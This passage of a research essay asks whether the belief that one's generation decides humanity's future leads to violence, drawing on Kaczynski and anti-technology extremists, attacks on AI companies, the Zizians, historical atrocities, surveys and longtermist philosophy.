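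Fleming's comparison with real environmentalists is useful because many of them also believed that a catastrophe was close. He cites Michael Loadenthal's study of 11,562 illegal incidents connected with the environmental and animal rights movements between 1973 and 2010. Only four were fatal attacks. Kaczynski carried out three, and the fourth was the murder of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn by an animal rights activist who said he had done it to protect Muslims. Earth First! damaged logging equipment and the Earth Liberation Front set fire to businesses, but both had a rule against harming people. Another group, Deep Green Resistance, has made the argument from decisive stakes, that lethal violence is justified to prevent a global ecological catastrophe, but as far as Fleming could find, it has never acted on it.

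Fleming thinks these activists avoided killing because they believed all life is sacred. This belief worked as a side constraint, a moral limit that people do not simply weigh against good results. Kaczynski saw nature as a violent struggle in which humans kill like other predators, so his love of nature did not stop him from killing. Radical environmentalists also had practical reasons for restraint, since a murder would have brought longer sentences and lost them public sympathy. Arsonists also need some luck to avoid killing anyone. Still, thousands of illegal acts with almost no deaths suggest that a firm rule against killing can survive among people who break many other laws and expect disaster.

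### Kaczynski's successors

In April 2011 a Mexican group called Individualidades Tendiendo a lo Salvaje (ITS, roughly "individualists tending towards the wild") began sending bombs to scientists. Fleming, quoted in UnHerd, says it picked up where Kaczynski left off. The group and its offshoots have since claimed attacks in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Greece, and many more in Mexico. Some of its claims are false. In 2017 it claimed to have killed a young woman found dead on a university campus in Mexico City, but a court later convicted her boyfriend.

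ITS abandoned Kaczynski's hope of a revolution. In *On the Margins of Terrorist Propaganda*, Torres Soriano examined everything the group published between 2011 and 2020. He described its writings as nihilistic and misanthropic, and found that the group did not use them to try to persuade or recruit anyone. People who want to save humanity before a deadline need allies, or at least a plan. ITS wanted neither, so belief in a decisive generation can hardly explain its violence.

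Lubrano (2025), in *Stop the Machines*, puts such groups in a wider current that he calls anti-technology extremism. He finds it in three movements that otherwise have little in common:

| Movement | Objection to technology | What it expects | Usual targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurrectionary anarchists | Elites are using it to build a "prison-society" | A conflict over technology, which has already begun | Infrastructure, research centres and technology companies, mostly without killing |
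| Eco-extremists, such as ITS | It is the enemy of wild nature | Industrial civilisation will destroy itself | Universities, banks and public places, with no concern for who gets hurt |
| Eco-fascists | It weakens the bond between a race and its land | A race war | People who are not white, and supposed race traitors |

According to Lubrano, all three see technology as a single machine that people cannot reform and expect an apocalypse, which makes them feel that time is short and helps them justify violence. That urgency fits the anarchists best, since they hope to stop the prison-society before it is complete. The eco-extremists expect the collapse to come anyway and see themselves as helping nature bring it about.

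Eco-fascists have killed the most people, but technology had little to do with whom they chose. Lubrano's example is the gunman who murdered 23 people, most of them Hispanic, in El Paso, Texas, in 2019. Fleming cites the objection that such men attack the same people and places as other far-right terrorists, and leave pipelines and dams alone. They have also used Kaczynski's ideas selectively. ICCT's *Ted Kaczynski, Anti-Technology Radicalism and Eco-Fascism*, a commentary from a counter-terrorism institute in The Hague, notes that Anders Breivik plagiarised Kaczynski's essay before his attacks in Norway in 2011. The man who shot ten Black people dead in Buffalo, New York, in 2022 quoted its criticisms of the left. Kaczynski disliked these admirers, and in a 2020 essay he called eco-fascism "an aberrant branch of leftism".

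Lubrano considers anti-technology extremism a fringe movement and warns that governments could confirm its story by overreacting. He told The National (2025) that people who want to destroy the technological world will probably fail, and that he saw no sign that the police were unable to cope.

### The attack of 10 April 2026

Eight months after that interview, someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) accuses Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of travelling to the city to kill Altman. It says he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair, and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there. The attack damaged property but killed nobody.

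Officers found a document on Moreno-Gama titled "Your Last Warning". According to the department, the first part argued against AI and called for killing AI companies' chief executives and investors, with a list of names and addresses. In it he admitted trying to kill his target and asked others to join him. The document ended with a letter telling the executive that if he lived, he should take it as "a sign from the divine" and redeem himself. Moreno-Gama had also emailed a version to his former college that day.

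The federal charges are attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries five to twenty years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. American law counts some incendiary devices as firearms. The U.S. attorney said prosecutors would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that the defendant meant to change public policy or coerce officials. California has charged him separately with attempted murder, and he has pleaded not guilty.

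At a hearing on 8 July, his lawyer said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the incident and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The court heard that his diagnosis would qualify him for diversion, in which a judge suspends the prosecution while the defendant gets treatment, but the defence was not yet asking for it. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial.

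If the document is what prosecutors say it is, the attack had a political purpose. The document's title suggests that its author thought time was running out. But the department's announcement doesn't say what he feared AI would do, so it doesn't show whether he thought humanity's whole future was at stake. He could have had a political motive even if he was psychotic. Fleming's reasoning about Kaczynski applies here too, since illness might help explain why someone became violent, while his ideas might help explain why he chose that house. Illness may explain more in this case than in Kaczynski's, because Kaczynski planned his attacks for years and refused to let anyone call him insane, whereas Moreno-Gama's own lawyer says he was psychotic when he acted. No trial has tested either explanation.

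Fear of what AI might do to humanity is only one source of anger at the industry. In the same week, someone damaged the front door of a city councillor's home in Indianapolis. Tech Policy Press' *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* includes that incident in a trend it attributes to opposition to local AI infrastructure, technology companies' closeness to government, and fear of AI's effects on society. *Beyond Misuse*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, stresses that when a decision made with AI harms people, they often cannot find a human to hold responsible. People can have all these complaints without believing that their generation will decide the future.

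### The Zizian killings

Some news reports have blamed fear of AI for six deaths connected with the Zizians, a loose circle around a blogger who writes as Ziz. Several members had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area hoping to help prevent AI from destroying humanity. They fell out with the organisations working on the problem, and in 2019 police arrested four of them at a protest outside one organisation's retreat.

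The violence began with a dispute over rent. In November 2022, prosecutors say, tenants from the circle attacked their landlord, Curtis Lind, in Vallejo, California, and he shot one of them dead. Weeks later, a married couple whose daughter had ties to the circle were shot at their home in Pennsylvania. On 17 January 2025, Lind was stabbed to death before he could testify about the attack on him. Three days later, a gunfight in Vermont killed David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, and a passenger in the car he had helped to stop.

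Prosecutors charged two tenants over the 2022 attack on Lind. They also charged a man with murdering Lind in 2025, allegedly to keep him from testifying. The surviving occupant of the car in Vermont pleaded not guilty to murdering Maland. At the end of 2025, no jury had convicted anyone of any of the killings, and nobody faced a murder charge over the deaths of the couple in Pennsylvania.

People who see a connection with AI point to a suggestion on Ziz's blog that the fate of all sentient life might depend on a very small number of people. But Ziz also taught there that killing animals for food is a monstrous crime and that one should never give in to threats. None of the dead worked on AI, and the charges do not describe any of the killings as an attempt to stop it. The motives prosecutors have alleged are more like those behind Aum's early murders of people who could expose the group.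 Fear of AI probably helped bring the circle together, and may have convinced some members that ordinary rules did not apply to them, but it does little to explain why these particular people died.

### Fear of technology and support for violence

Cases like these can't show whether fear of technology makes people in general more willing to accept violence. A 2026 study of American adults, published in *Terrorism and Political Violence*, found "a robust association between technological fear and support for political violence", as quoted in *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), an article from the extremism research network GNET. In statistics, "robust" usually means that a result holds up when researchers change their assumptions, so the association could still be small.

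The association also doesn't show that one attitude causes the other. Distrust of the government and large companies might lead people both to fear new technology and to approve of violence. And people who tell a survey that violence is justified wouldn't necessarily commit it. The political scientist Sean Westwood and his colleagues showed in 2022 that vague questions and careless answers make Americans look more supportive of political violence than they are. Even 1% of American adults would be more than two and a half million people, while very few people have attacked AI companies or their staff. The finding is therefore more useful for judging how much sympathy an attacker might attract than for predicting who will attack.

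### The campaigners against AI

Most people who campaign to stop the development of more powerful AI want laws or treaties. PauseAI, an international group that wants governments to halt the training of the most powerful systems, rules out violence. Stop AI, a smaller group in San Francisco, breaks the law by blocking the entrances to AI companies' offices, but it also commits its members to non-violence.

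Stop AI had to enforce that commitment in November 2025. According to the group, one of its founders assaulted another member who would not give him access to the group's money, and said things that suggested he had given up on non-violence. The group feared he might get a weapon and use it against people who work on AI. Although its members shared his fear that AI could wipe out humanity, they expelled him and warned the police and AI companies' security staff. OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices.

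Campaigners who think extinction is likely also have a practical reason to reject attacks on executives, which is that killing one would not make anyone safer. Several companies in the United States and China are building similar systems, and a company that lost its chief executive would still have its staff and computers. An attack would also make it easier for the companies to dismiss peaceful critics as dangerous.

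## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Across the seven cases, the scale of the harm depended less on how firmly people believed their generation was decisive than on whether they controlled a government and whether anyone could still stop them. Stalin, who feared that the Soviet Union would fall within ten years, led a government that exported grain during a famine. The members of Stop AI warned the police about one of their own founders, even though they feared that AI could wipe out humanity. The belief did affect whom people chose as victims and how hard they found it to stop.

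| Case | What was at stake | Deadline | Who stood in the way | Was the danger real? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French Terror | Liberty for all mankind | A few months | Royalists, rebels and "conspirators" | Yes, though it was receding by mid-1794 |
| Taiping | God's rule over the whole world | None stated | "Demons", who came to include the Manchus | No, though Qing misrule was |
| Soviet Union | The end of class rule everywhere | Ten years from 1931 | The bourgeoisie, then "kulaks" | Yes, but Stalin did not foresee who would invade |
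| Eugenics | The heredity of a nation or race | A few generations | The "unfit" | No |
| Population control | Mankind's survival (Ehrlich), national prosperity (India, China) | About a decade (Ehrlich), 2000 (China) | Couples with several children | Partly: growth was fast, but the mass famine never came |
| Aum Shinrikyo | The world's survival, later only the group's | 1999–2003, later 1995 | Critics and defectors, then the public | Nuclear war was possible, but the prophecy was false |
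| Anti-technology attacks | Human freedom (Kaczynski) | 40 to 100 years (Kaczynski) | Scientists and executives | Disputed |

Whether the danger was real made little difference to how people behaved. Foreign armies were invading France in 1793, whereas the decline that eugenicists feared would have been slow and reversible. Both the French revolutionaries and the eugenicists still decided they had to use force. Shorter deadlines did not mean more deaths either. Hong Xiuquan set no deadline, yet his movement fought the deadliest of these wars.

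### A class of people in the way

Each movement found a group of people to blame, and most defined the group by what its members were rather than by what they had done. The Jacobins detained relatives of nobles, Latsis told the Cheka to ask about a prisoner's class, and the Taiping killed Manchu children. The labels "suspect", "kulak" and "feeble-minded" were also loose, and all came to cover people whom few had in mind at the start, because the officials who used them also decided who fitted them.

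India and China are partly an exception. Officials there wanted parents to have fewer children but did not want to get rid of the parents, which is probably one reason most of the coercion went no further than surgery.

Leader Maynard's *Rethinking the Role of Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (2014) identifies six arguments that recur when people justify the mass killing of civilians. Perpetrators describe their victims as less than human, as guilty of great crimes, or as a threat. They describe themselves as virtuous and as having no choice, and they claim that huge future benefits outweigh the deaths. Bolsheviks, for example, were told to throw their "bourgeois humanitarianism out of the window". Similarly, Himmler told his generals that sparing children would have been cowardly.

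Leader Maynard calls the argument from future benefits "future-bias". People who make it weigh certain deaths against benefits that may never come, without discounting the benefits for that uncertainty. This is close to the argument from decisive stakes, but he also finds it in justifications of extreme or abusive military policies, so people can make the mistake without a theory about humanity's whole future.

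People who believed their generation was decisive often said that the future depended entirely on what they chose to do, but also that they had no choice about how to do it. In one speech, Stalin told his managers that success depended "only on us" and that slowing down was impossible.

### Deadlines and bad news

A deadline gave leaders a reason to skip a check. Robespierre wanted faster trials under looser rules. Karan Singh thought India could not wait for education and development to bring down the birth rate, and Song Jian persuaded China's leaders that they could not risk a two-child rule. Often, the check they skipped might have shown that they were wrong. A proper trial could have shown that the accused was not a conspirator, and the experiment in Yicheng, which China began only in 1985, suggested that a two-child rule would have worked.

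When a policy failed, leaders tended to conclude that they had not used enough force. Soviet industry missed its target in 1930, and the government set a higher one for 1931. When peasants could not deliver their grain quotas, officials searched their homes. Some eugenicists thought sterilisation was working too slowly and proposed tracking down the carriers. Asahara turned to weapons after failing to convert enough people. Good news did not necessarily persuade people to ease off either. Robespierre warned that victories made people complacent, and the World Bank's staff still welcomed India's sterilisation drive after noting that the birth rate was already falling faster.

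Some movements backed down. The British Eugenics Society removed Fisher's figure from its main pamphlet after Tredgold challenged it, and the Chinese Communist Party dismissed Qian Xinzhong when his campaign angered the countryside. In both cases, the people who objected could make the leaders pay attention.

### Who held power

| Case | Control of a state | Checks that remained | Scale of harm |
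|---|---|---|---|
| French Terror | Yes | The Convention, which could arrest the Committee's members | Nearly 17,000 executed under sentence, about 200,000 dead in the Vendée on both sides |
| Taiping | Yes, over nearly 30 million people | None that could remove a leader | Tens of thousands of Manchus massacred, 20–30 million dead in the whole war |
| Soviet Union | Yes | Almost none after 1929 | 5.5 to 8.7 million dead in the famine, besides the Red Terror |
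| Eugenics | Through laws in democracies, directly in Nazi Germany | Parliaments and courts in democracies, very few in Germany | More than 500,000 sterilised, about 70,000 patients gassed by August 1941 |
| Population control | Yes | In India an election, once Gandhi called one; in China only the party itself | About 8 million sterilised in India in a year and 21 million in China in 1983, an unknown share by force |
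| Aum Shinrikyo | No | Police and courts, which acted late | 27 dead in the crimes for which a court convicted Asahara |
| Anti-technology attacks | No | Police and courts | Three dead and 23 injured by Kaczynski |

The eugenics row leaves out the roughly six million Jews the Nazis murdered, because antisemitism explains that genocide much better than fear of hereditary decline does.

The two movements without a state harmed far fewer people than the others, although their leaders were no less convinced. Asahara thought his followers would decide the fate of the world, and his group killed 27 people. Indira Gandhi's government oversaw the sterilisation of eight million people, although her ministers spoke only of the nation's future. Ehrlich was more alarmed than Gandhi or her ministers, but he could only write books and appear on television.

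Some groups held much the same belief but had different powers. British and German eugenicists shared a fear, but only the Germans had a dictatorship to act on it. Many Indian officials were as worried about population in 1967 as in 1976, but in 1967 the cabinet could still say no.

These comparisons are rough. A sterilisation is a different kind of harm from a death, and the Chinese and French totals include people killed by the other side. Governments also have armies, prisons and tax collectors, so almost any bad policy does more damage when a government carries it out. The gap in harm between governments and other groups could narrow, since Aum's scientists were trying to make weapons that could kill thousands of people without an army.

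Among governments, formal limits on the leader seem to matter more than popular involvement. *From Repression to Genocide* (Gates and Aydin 2008) reports that such limits reduce mass killing, while mass political participation on its own makes a government more likely to target civilians. The Terror fits this finding fairly well. Armed crowds helped the Jacobins take control of the Convention, which later brought Robespierre down by using its power to arrest its own members. India fits less well, because voters ended the sterilisation drive after the Emergency had removed most of the formal limits.

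### Did the belief cause the harm?

The belief isn't enough to produce violence. Most apocalyptic groups are peaceful, and so are most campaigners who think AI could end humanity. Violence on this scale also happens without the belief. Leader Maynard mentions the American massacres of Native Americans, the German annihilation of the Herero in south-west Africa and the exploitation of the Congo under Belgian rule. The motives in these cases included profit and the wish to punish rebels. A common estimate puts the Congo's population loss under King Leopold II at around ten million, though nobody took a reliable census. The men who ran the Congo wanted rubber and ivory. Leader Maynard stresses that they did have an ideology, because colonialism taught them that Africans' lives counted for less, but they didn't need to think their generation would settle humanity's future.

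A belief can contribute to killing without being necessary or sufficient for it, and can do so at different stages. Some ideas make people want to kill, some make killing seem permissible, and some help killers live with what they have done. Stalin's deadline was probably a motive, since it gave him a reason to refuse a slower plan. Saint-Just's doctrine about enemies made killing seem permissible to deputies who already had good reason to fear the rebels. Himmler's talk of grandchildren was a late justification, made when most of the victims were already dead. Leader Maynard warns against treating these as harmless, because mass killings go on for months and the same people have to keep taking part.

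In a later book, *Ideology and Mass Killing* (2022), Leader Maynard argues that scholars have overemphasised utopian dreams. He thinks perpetrators mainly rely on ordinary ideas about security, such as self-defence and military necessity, and push them to extremes. If he is right, belief in a decisive generation is just one of several ways to make an enemy look dangerous enough to kill. This account fits the Terror and most of what Himmler said well. It fits the Soviet famine only partly, because fear of war lay behind Stalin's plan but the peasants who starved were mostly obstacles to meeting a grain target. It hardly fits sterilisation in Sweden or the United States, which a theory of killing does not claim to explain, because nobody suspected the patients of plotting anything.

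Circumstances matter a great deal too. *Triggers of state-led mass killing*, which covers all countries from 1989 to 2017, identifies battlefield losses and coups as the most powerful triggers. But as Leader Maynard points out, most wars and upheavals pass without mass killing, so a crisis alone does not explain it either. The belief seems to have mattered most when a crisis, or the fear of one, coincided with unchecked power. It probably accounted for the largest share of the harm in the Soviet famine and the German sterilisation programme, and the smallest in the Vendée and the attacks by ITS.

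### The trouble with choosing cases by how they ended

All seven cases are well known because people got hurt. Anyone who studies only such cases will keep finding the belief that one's own generation is decisive, and may conclude that it usually leads to violence. But these cases can't show how often it does, because they leave out the peaceful movements and the governments that had similar fears and did nothing drastic. Historians also search the speeches of Robespierre and Stalin for signs of the belief because they know what followed, and they give much less attention to a minister who said the same things and then lost a vote.

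One way to avoid this problem is to start from a complete list of leaders, violent or not. Kim (2016), in *Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing*, used data on 162 countries from 1955 to 2004. He counted leaders as revolutionary if they took power through force or mass protest and then radically changed at least three of seven areas, such as property, religion or the official ideology. This is only a rough proxy for believing that one's generation is decisive, but such leaders often think they are breaking with the past for good.

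Revolutionary leaders were in charge for 18 of the 41 mass killings that governments began in those years, or 44%. But a mass killing began in only about 2% of the 839 country-years in which such leaders were in power (one country-year is one country in one year), so the 44% figure does not show that revolutionaries are nearly always murderous.

Even after adjusting for war, instability, income and other differences, Kim estimates a yearly risk of 1.3% under a revolutionary leader and 0.3% under any other. War raised the risk at least as much, from 0.3% to 1.7% for a civil war and from 0.5% to 3% for a war between states. Leaders who seized power in coups without trying to remake society were not clearly more dangerous than leaders who took office normally. The extra risk under revolutionary leaders lasted well beyond the first few years, which suggests that the chaos after a revolution does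 not fully explain it.

The risk was clearly higher only for revolutionary leaders with what researchers call an exclusionary ideology, which "justifies efforts to restrict, persecute, or eliminate certain categories of people". This supports the idea that naming a class of people as the obstacle is the dangerous step. The finding is a little circular, though, because an ideology that justifies persecution is by definition likely to go with persecution, and the people who classified the regimes may have known which ones had killed. Kim also acknowledges he cannot separate the leaders' ideas from their experience of armed struggle and the loyal organisations they built during it. His figures don't cover groups like Aum, because he counted only killings by governments.

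### Who supports extreme action?

Surveys are another way to avoid choosing cases by their outcome, since they include people who have never hurt anyone. For *End of world beliefs are common*, Matthew Billet and his colleagues developed their questions in six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada. They then surveyed 1,409 American adults in 2025, after registering their hypotheses and analysis plan. The respondents were Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion.

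Felton (2026) reports in *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* that 28.9% of respondents in that survey agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. The wording of such questions matters. The Pew Research Center found in 2022 that 39% of Americans thought humanity was "living in the end times". In another 2022 survey, reported in *Single-year change in views of democracy and society*, 43% agreed at least somewhat that the chaos in America was evidence of the biblical end times. Billet told DW that some people take the end of the world to mean human extinction, and others a transformation of civilisation, sometimes into a utopia.

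The researchers used 25 questions to measure five dimensions of belief about the end of the world: how close it is, whether humans will cause it, whether a supernatural force will, how much control the respondent has over it, and whether it will be good or bad.

Each respondent then read about one randomly chosen kind of global risk (economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological). The researchers asked respondents how severe the risk was, how much of it they would tolerate, and whether they would support three "extreme actions" against it. These were spending 10% of America's GDP on the problem, imposing martial law, and completely overthrowing the government and social order.

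People who thought the end was near rated the risks as more severe. They were also more willing to support extreme action, as were people who thought humans would cause the end. People who felt some personal control over the end were also more willing to accept drastic measures, Billet said in UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*. These views roughly match two parts of the belief in a decisive generation, that time is short and that we are the ones who must act.

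StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) reports that end-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, and about 16% of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate. These effects are moderate, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.4, which is respectable for a survey but leaves most of the variation unexplained. For extreme action, StudyFinds gives the direction of the links but not their size. It also presents the 15% alongside a figure of less than 6% for political conservatism, but the two are not comparable because the smaller figure measures how well politics predicts end-of-world beliefs.

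Belief in divine control, by contrast, was associated with less support for extreme action. If God has already decided how the world will end, martial law won't prevent it, and a believer who expects something better afterwards may not want to prevent it. Belief in an afterlife may also make the end less frightening. *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine*, by Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues, reports five studies. In two, people who firmly believed in an immortal soul showed less resistance to an article predicting humanity's end. In the other three, thinking about symbolic immortality made such believers more resistant to the evidence.

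The survey's question about divine causes does not distinguish people who are waiting for God to act from those who think God has given them orders. Hong Xiuquan, who believed God had commanded him to kill demons, would have scored high on divine control.

People who thought the end would be a good thing tolerated more risk, as one might expect, but they were also more supportive of extreme action, which puzzled the researchers. Petrova (2026) notes in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking did not explain the pattern. Perhaps some of them liked the extreme actions for their own sake, since overthrowing the social order would appeal to people who expect a better one to follow.

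The survey is weak evidence about violence. It measured attitudes only once, so some other trait might produce both the beliefs and the support for extreme action, even though the researchers controlled for several traits, such as neuroticism and conservatism. A legislature could also vote to spend 10% of GDP without hurting anyone. If most of the link came from the question about that spending, we would learn little from it about killing or coercion.

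Many people who say they expect the world to end don't act as if they do. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) cites an international poll from May 2012 in which 8% of people named that December, when a cycle of the Mayan calendar ended, as the date of the apocalypse. Few of them seem to have taken out large loans, as they might have if they had expected the world to end before repayment was due.

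Avery Goods, writing for the University of Michigan Center for Political Studies, surveyed 2,053 Americans in April 2024 and found that those with the bleakest view of the country's future were less motivated to vote and less likely to volunteer, donate or attend rallies. This does not contradict Billet's results, because Goods measured a sense that the problems were beyond anyone's control, and people who feel that way have little reason to vote or fight.

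## Whether decisive stakes can justify extreme means

The seven cases don't prove that the argument from decisive stakes is unsound. Robespierre, Stalin and the others may have reasoned well from false beliefs. If so, someone with true beliefs could follow the same reasoning and do the right thing. Philosophers who write about the far future have put numbers on the stakes, which makes the argument easier to test.

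### The argument in numbers

Suppose a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives, and some action would cut the risk of extinction by one in a million. The action's expected benefit, with each outcome weighted by its probability, is a million lives. If it also means killing a thousand people, the expected gain is still 999,000 lives. Anyone who thinks the right act is always the one with the best expected outcome seems committed to calling the killing permissible, and even a duty.

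In this argument, present and future people count equally, and future people outweigh the victims because there are so many of them. A trillion is a modest figure in this literature. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, quoted in Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), calculated with "only" 100 trillion lives to come. On that assumption, cutting the near-term risk of extinction by one in a hundred million is worth a million lives. But they were comparing ways to give money to charity, which doesn't require killing anyone.

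### Singer, Torres and the replies

Greaves and MacAskill are longtermists, meaning they think improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The philosopher Émile Torres, who wrote the Current Affairs essay, used to be one too. Torres now thinks longtermism has "all the ingredients necessary for a genocidal catastrophe", because people who believe the stakes are that high may use "extraordinary means" against anyone who stands in their way.

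Singer (2021) wrote in *The Hinge of History* that Marx's vision of communism as the goal of history had given Lenin and Stalin a justification for their crimes. Singer did not suggest that any living longtermist would accept atrocities, but he pointed out that Marx had not foreseen a reign of terror in his name either. He advised people who want to prevent extinction to choose methods that also help people now, such as reducing poverty, so that the effort does some good even if the present is not decisive.

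One reader who replied to Singer online objected that his warning would apply to any view that ranks problems by importance. Someone could have told the young Singer, who was campaigning for animals, that concern for billions of suffering animals might one day justify genocide. Another reader answered that some moral views forbid atrocities on principle, whereas a utilitarian forbids them only if they turn out badly. That seems right, and it makes the warning most relevant to people who decide by expected outcomes alone. Singer's advice about poverty is less convincing, because relieving poverty is unlikely to prevent extinction as effectively as work on a specific danger.

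*Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* accuses Torres of selective quotation. Torres quotes Nick Bostrom as saying that reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential) should be priority "one, two, three and four". Bostrom's sentence begins "for standard utilitarians", and he is not one. The reply also argues that longtermists are unusually careful people who give to charity and often avoid meat, and that many of them give weight to several moral theories, which discourages drastic acts. Good character is weak protection, though. Robespierre, who later helped lead the Terror, asked for the death penalty to be abolished in 1791. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* objects that Torres relies mainly on thought experiments and what they might imply. That is fair criticism of Torres's account of longtermists, but it leaves open whether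 the arithmetic of existential risk permits killing.

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) limits its argument so that high stakes alone do not justify extreme means. It claims that people ought to choose an option close to the best for the far future when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively small, and the option violates no serious side constraint, such as the rule against killing innocent people. Choosing a charity or a career can meet all three conditions, but killing a thousand people fails the third.

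In a footnote they ask whether longtermism would justify the guillotine if the French Revolution had good effects in the long run. They answer no, for two reasons. Constraints as serious as the one against killing may be absolute or nearly so, and there is almost always another way to do about as much good. France, they write, could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror. A strict utilitarian cannot appeal to the first reason, because strict utilitarianism recognises no such constraints. The second is a factual claim, and the word "almost" leaves some cases open.

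### Small chances of enormous benefits

In the example of the trillion future people, the thousand victims are certain to die, but the chance that their deaths prevent extinction is only one in a million. Many people who otherwise accept reasoning by expected value reject it here. Philosophers call following it even when the probability is this small "fanaticism", and Greaves and MacAskill consider the charge of fanaticism one of the most plausible objections to their own view.

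Refusing also has a drawback, as Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown. If someone with a certain benefit is offered a very slightly lower chance of a much larger one, accepting seems reasonable. But if they keep accepting such offers, their chance of winning anything eventually becomes tiny. To avoid this, they must at some step refuse a very slightly lower chance of a larger prize, however much larger it is. Greaves and MacAskill tentatively side with expected value. They also note that people wear seat belts and cycle helmets to guard against risks of about one in a million.

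An estimate of one in a million is usually unreliable, because the chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind it is likely to be far higher than that. But this does not refute the argument from decisive stakes, because Robespierre and Stalin thought that disaster was likely and that their measures would probably prevent it. Their reasoning has to be tested on the assumption that both probabilities are high.

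### How often a convinced person would be right

Suppose that extreme means are truly needed in 1% of the situations in which somebody considers them. Suppose also that people become convinced of the need in 90% of those situations, and in 10% of the rest. In a thousand situations, the results would be:

| | Convinced | Not convinced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme means needed | 9 | 1 | 10 |
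| Not needed | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Suppose violence is necessary in 10 of 1,000 situations, and people judge correctly 90% of the time whether or not it is necessary. They will be convinced that it is necessary 108 times but right only nine times, or about 8% of the time, because the situations in which it is unnecessary are so much more common. For a convinced person to be right even half the time, the rate of false conviction would have to fall from 10% to below 1%.

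These percentages are invented. Nobody knows how often extreme means are needed, and someone who puts the figure at 10% would reach a different answer, because a convinced person would then be right half the time. But the figure is unlikely to be high, since extreme means are needed only when three conditions all hold: the danger is real, ordinary methods would fail, and violence would work.

A believer in expected value can reply that it is enough for 8% of the groups to be right. Suppose each of the nine correct groups cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million, so that together they save nine million lives in expectation. If all 108 groups kill a thousand people each, they kill 108,000. Acting on conviction still seems to save far more lives than it takes.

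That calculation assumes that the 99 mistaken groups do no harm beyond the killings themselves. Violence can also make extinction more likely, for instance by discrediting everyone else working on the danger, by starting a war, or by giving power to people whose mistakes nobody can correct. If each mistaken group raises the risk by only one in ten million, a tenth of the amount by which a correct group lowers it, the 99 groups together cause the loss of 9.9 million lives, and the policy does more harm than good.

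With a thousand trillion future people instead of one trillion, the policy's gains and losses both grow a thousandfold, so the losses still exceed the gains. The case for the policy therefore depends on whether violence by convinced people lowers the risk more than it raises it, and the size of the stakes is no evidence either way. Dewey made much the same objection to Trotsky when he asked for evidence that class war would lead to freedom. Some mistaken violence might reduce the risk by accident, but merely hoping for that does not justify killing.

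Greaves and MacAskill give an example of how someone who cares about the far future can be wrong about how to improve it. In the Middle Ages, such a person would probably not have thought of promoting science, and might instead have supported spreading Christianity, "perhaps by violence". Greaves and MacAskill don't think this undermines reasoning by expected value, since people can only use what they know. That is a reasonable defence of a donor, who can give to something else next year, but people who kill for a mistaken theory cannot undo the killings.

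### Minds that look for reasons to take power

The 10% rate of false conviction may be too low, because people who want power have a motive to be convinced. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, argued that everyone has evolved this bias. On his account, our ancestors sincerely believed they would rule better than the corrupt people in charge, took power, and then used it for themselves, which helped them leave more descendants. People today therefore run on "corrupted hardware". When seizing power seems altruistic to someone, that feeling is poor evidence that it would do any good.

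Yudkowsky proposed a seemingly contradictory rule that people who care about their tribe should not cheat their way into power, even when doing so really would help it. He included cases where cheating really would help because people told to distrust what merely seems beneficial will answer that their own case is an exception. He still judges acts by their results and does not consider the rule a basic moral truth. He thinks humans get better results if they refuse to reason from good ends to murder or theft. He did not extend the rule to an AI whose estimates were accurate, because he attributed the tendency to be corrupted by power to human evolution.

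His evolutionary explanation is hard to test, but the rule requires only that people often overrate the case for giving themselves power, whatever the cause. If bias raises the rate of false conviction from 10% to 30%, a convinced person is right about 3% of the time.

### Certain sacrifices for an uncertain future

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in "Utopia and Violence" (1947) that the misery of one generation must not serve as a mere means to the happiness of later ones, however much happiness is promised and however many generations would enjoy it. His practical objection, in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), was that rebuilding a whole society takes concentrated power, and rulers with that much power tend to suppress complaints, so they do not find out when their plan is failing. Soviet officials, for example, denied that there was a famine in 1933.

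Isaiah Berlin thought that belief in perfect societies leads to slaughter. In "The Pursuit of the Ideal" (1988), he wrote that we can be sure only of the sacrifice, because the ideal people died for has not arrived. Leaders then ask for more sacrifices, partly because stopping would mean admitting that the earlier ones were wasted.

Popper and Berlin had utopias in mind, and preventing extinction is a different aim. Popper urged governments to fight concrete evils instead of pursuing abstract goods, and extinction would be a concrete evil, so his moral objection is weaker against someone who wants only to avert a disaster. His practical objection and Berlin's point about certainty apply just as well, because whether killing will avert a disaster is as uncertain beforehand as whether it will create a paradise.

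### Do side constraints give way?

Someone who accepts side constraints can agree that killing the thousand would have the best expected outcome and still say it is wrong. Robert Nozick gave side constraints their best-known defence in 1974. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen uses them to point out a gap in the reasoning from "this would be best for the far future" to "we ought to do it". He also rejects the principle that constraints become insignificant whenever the stakes are high.

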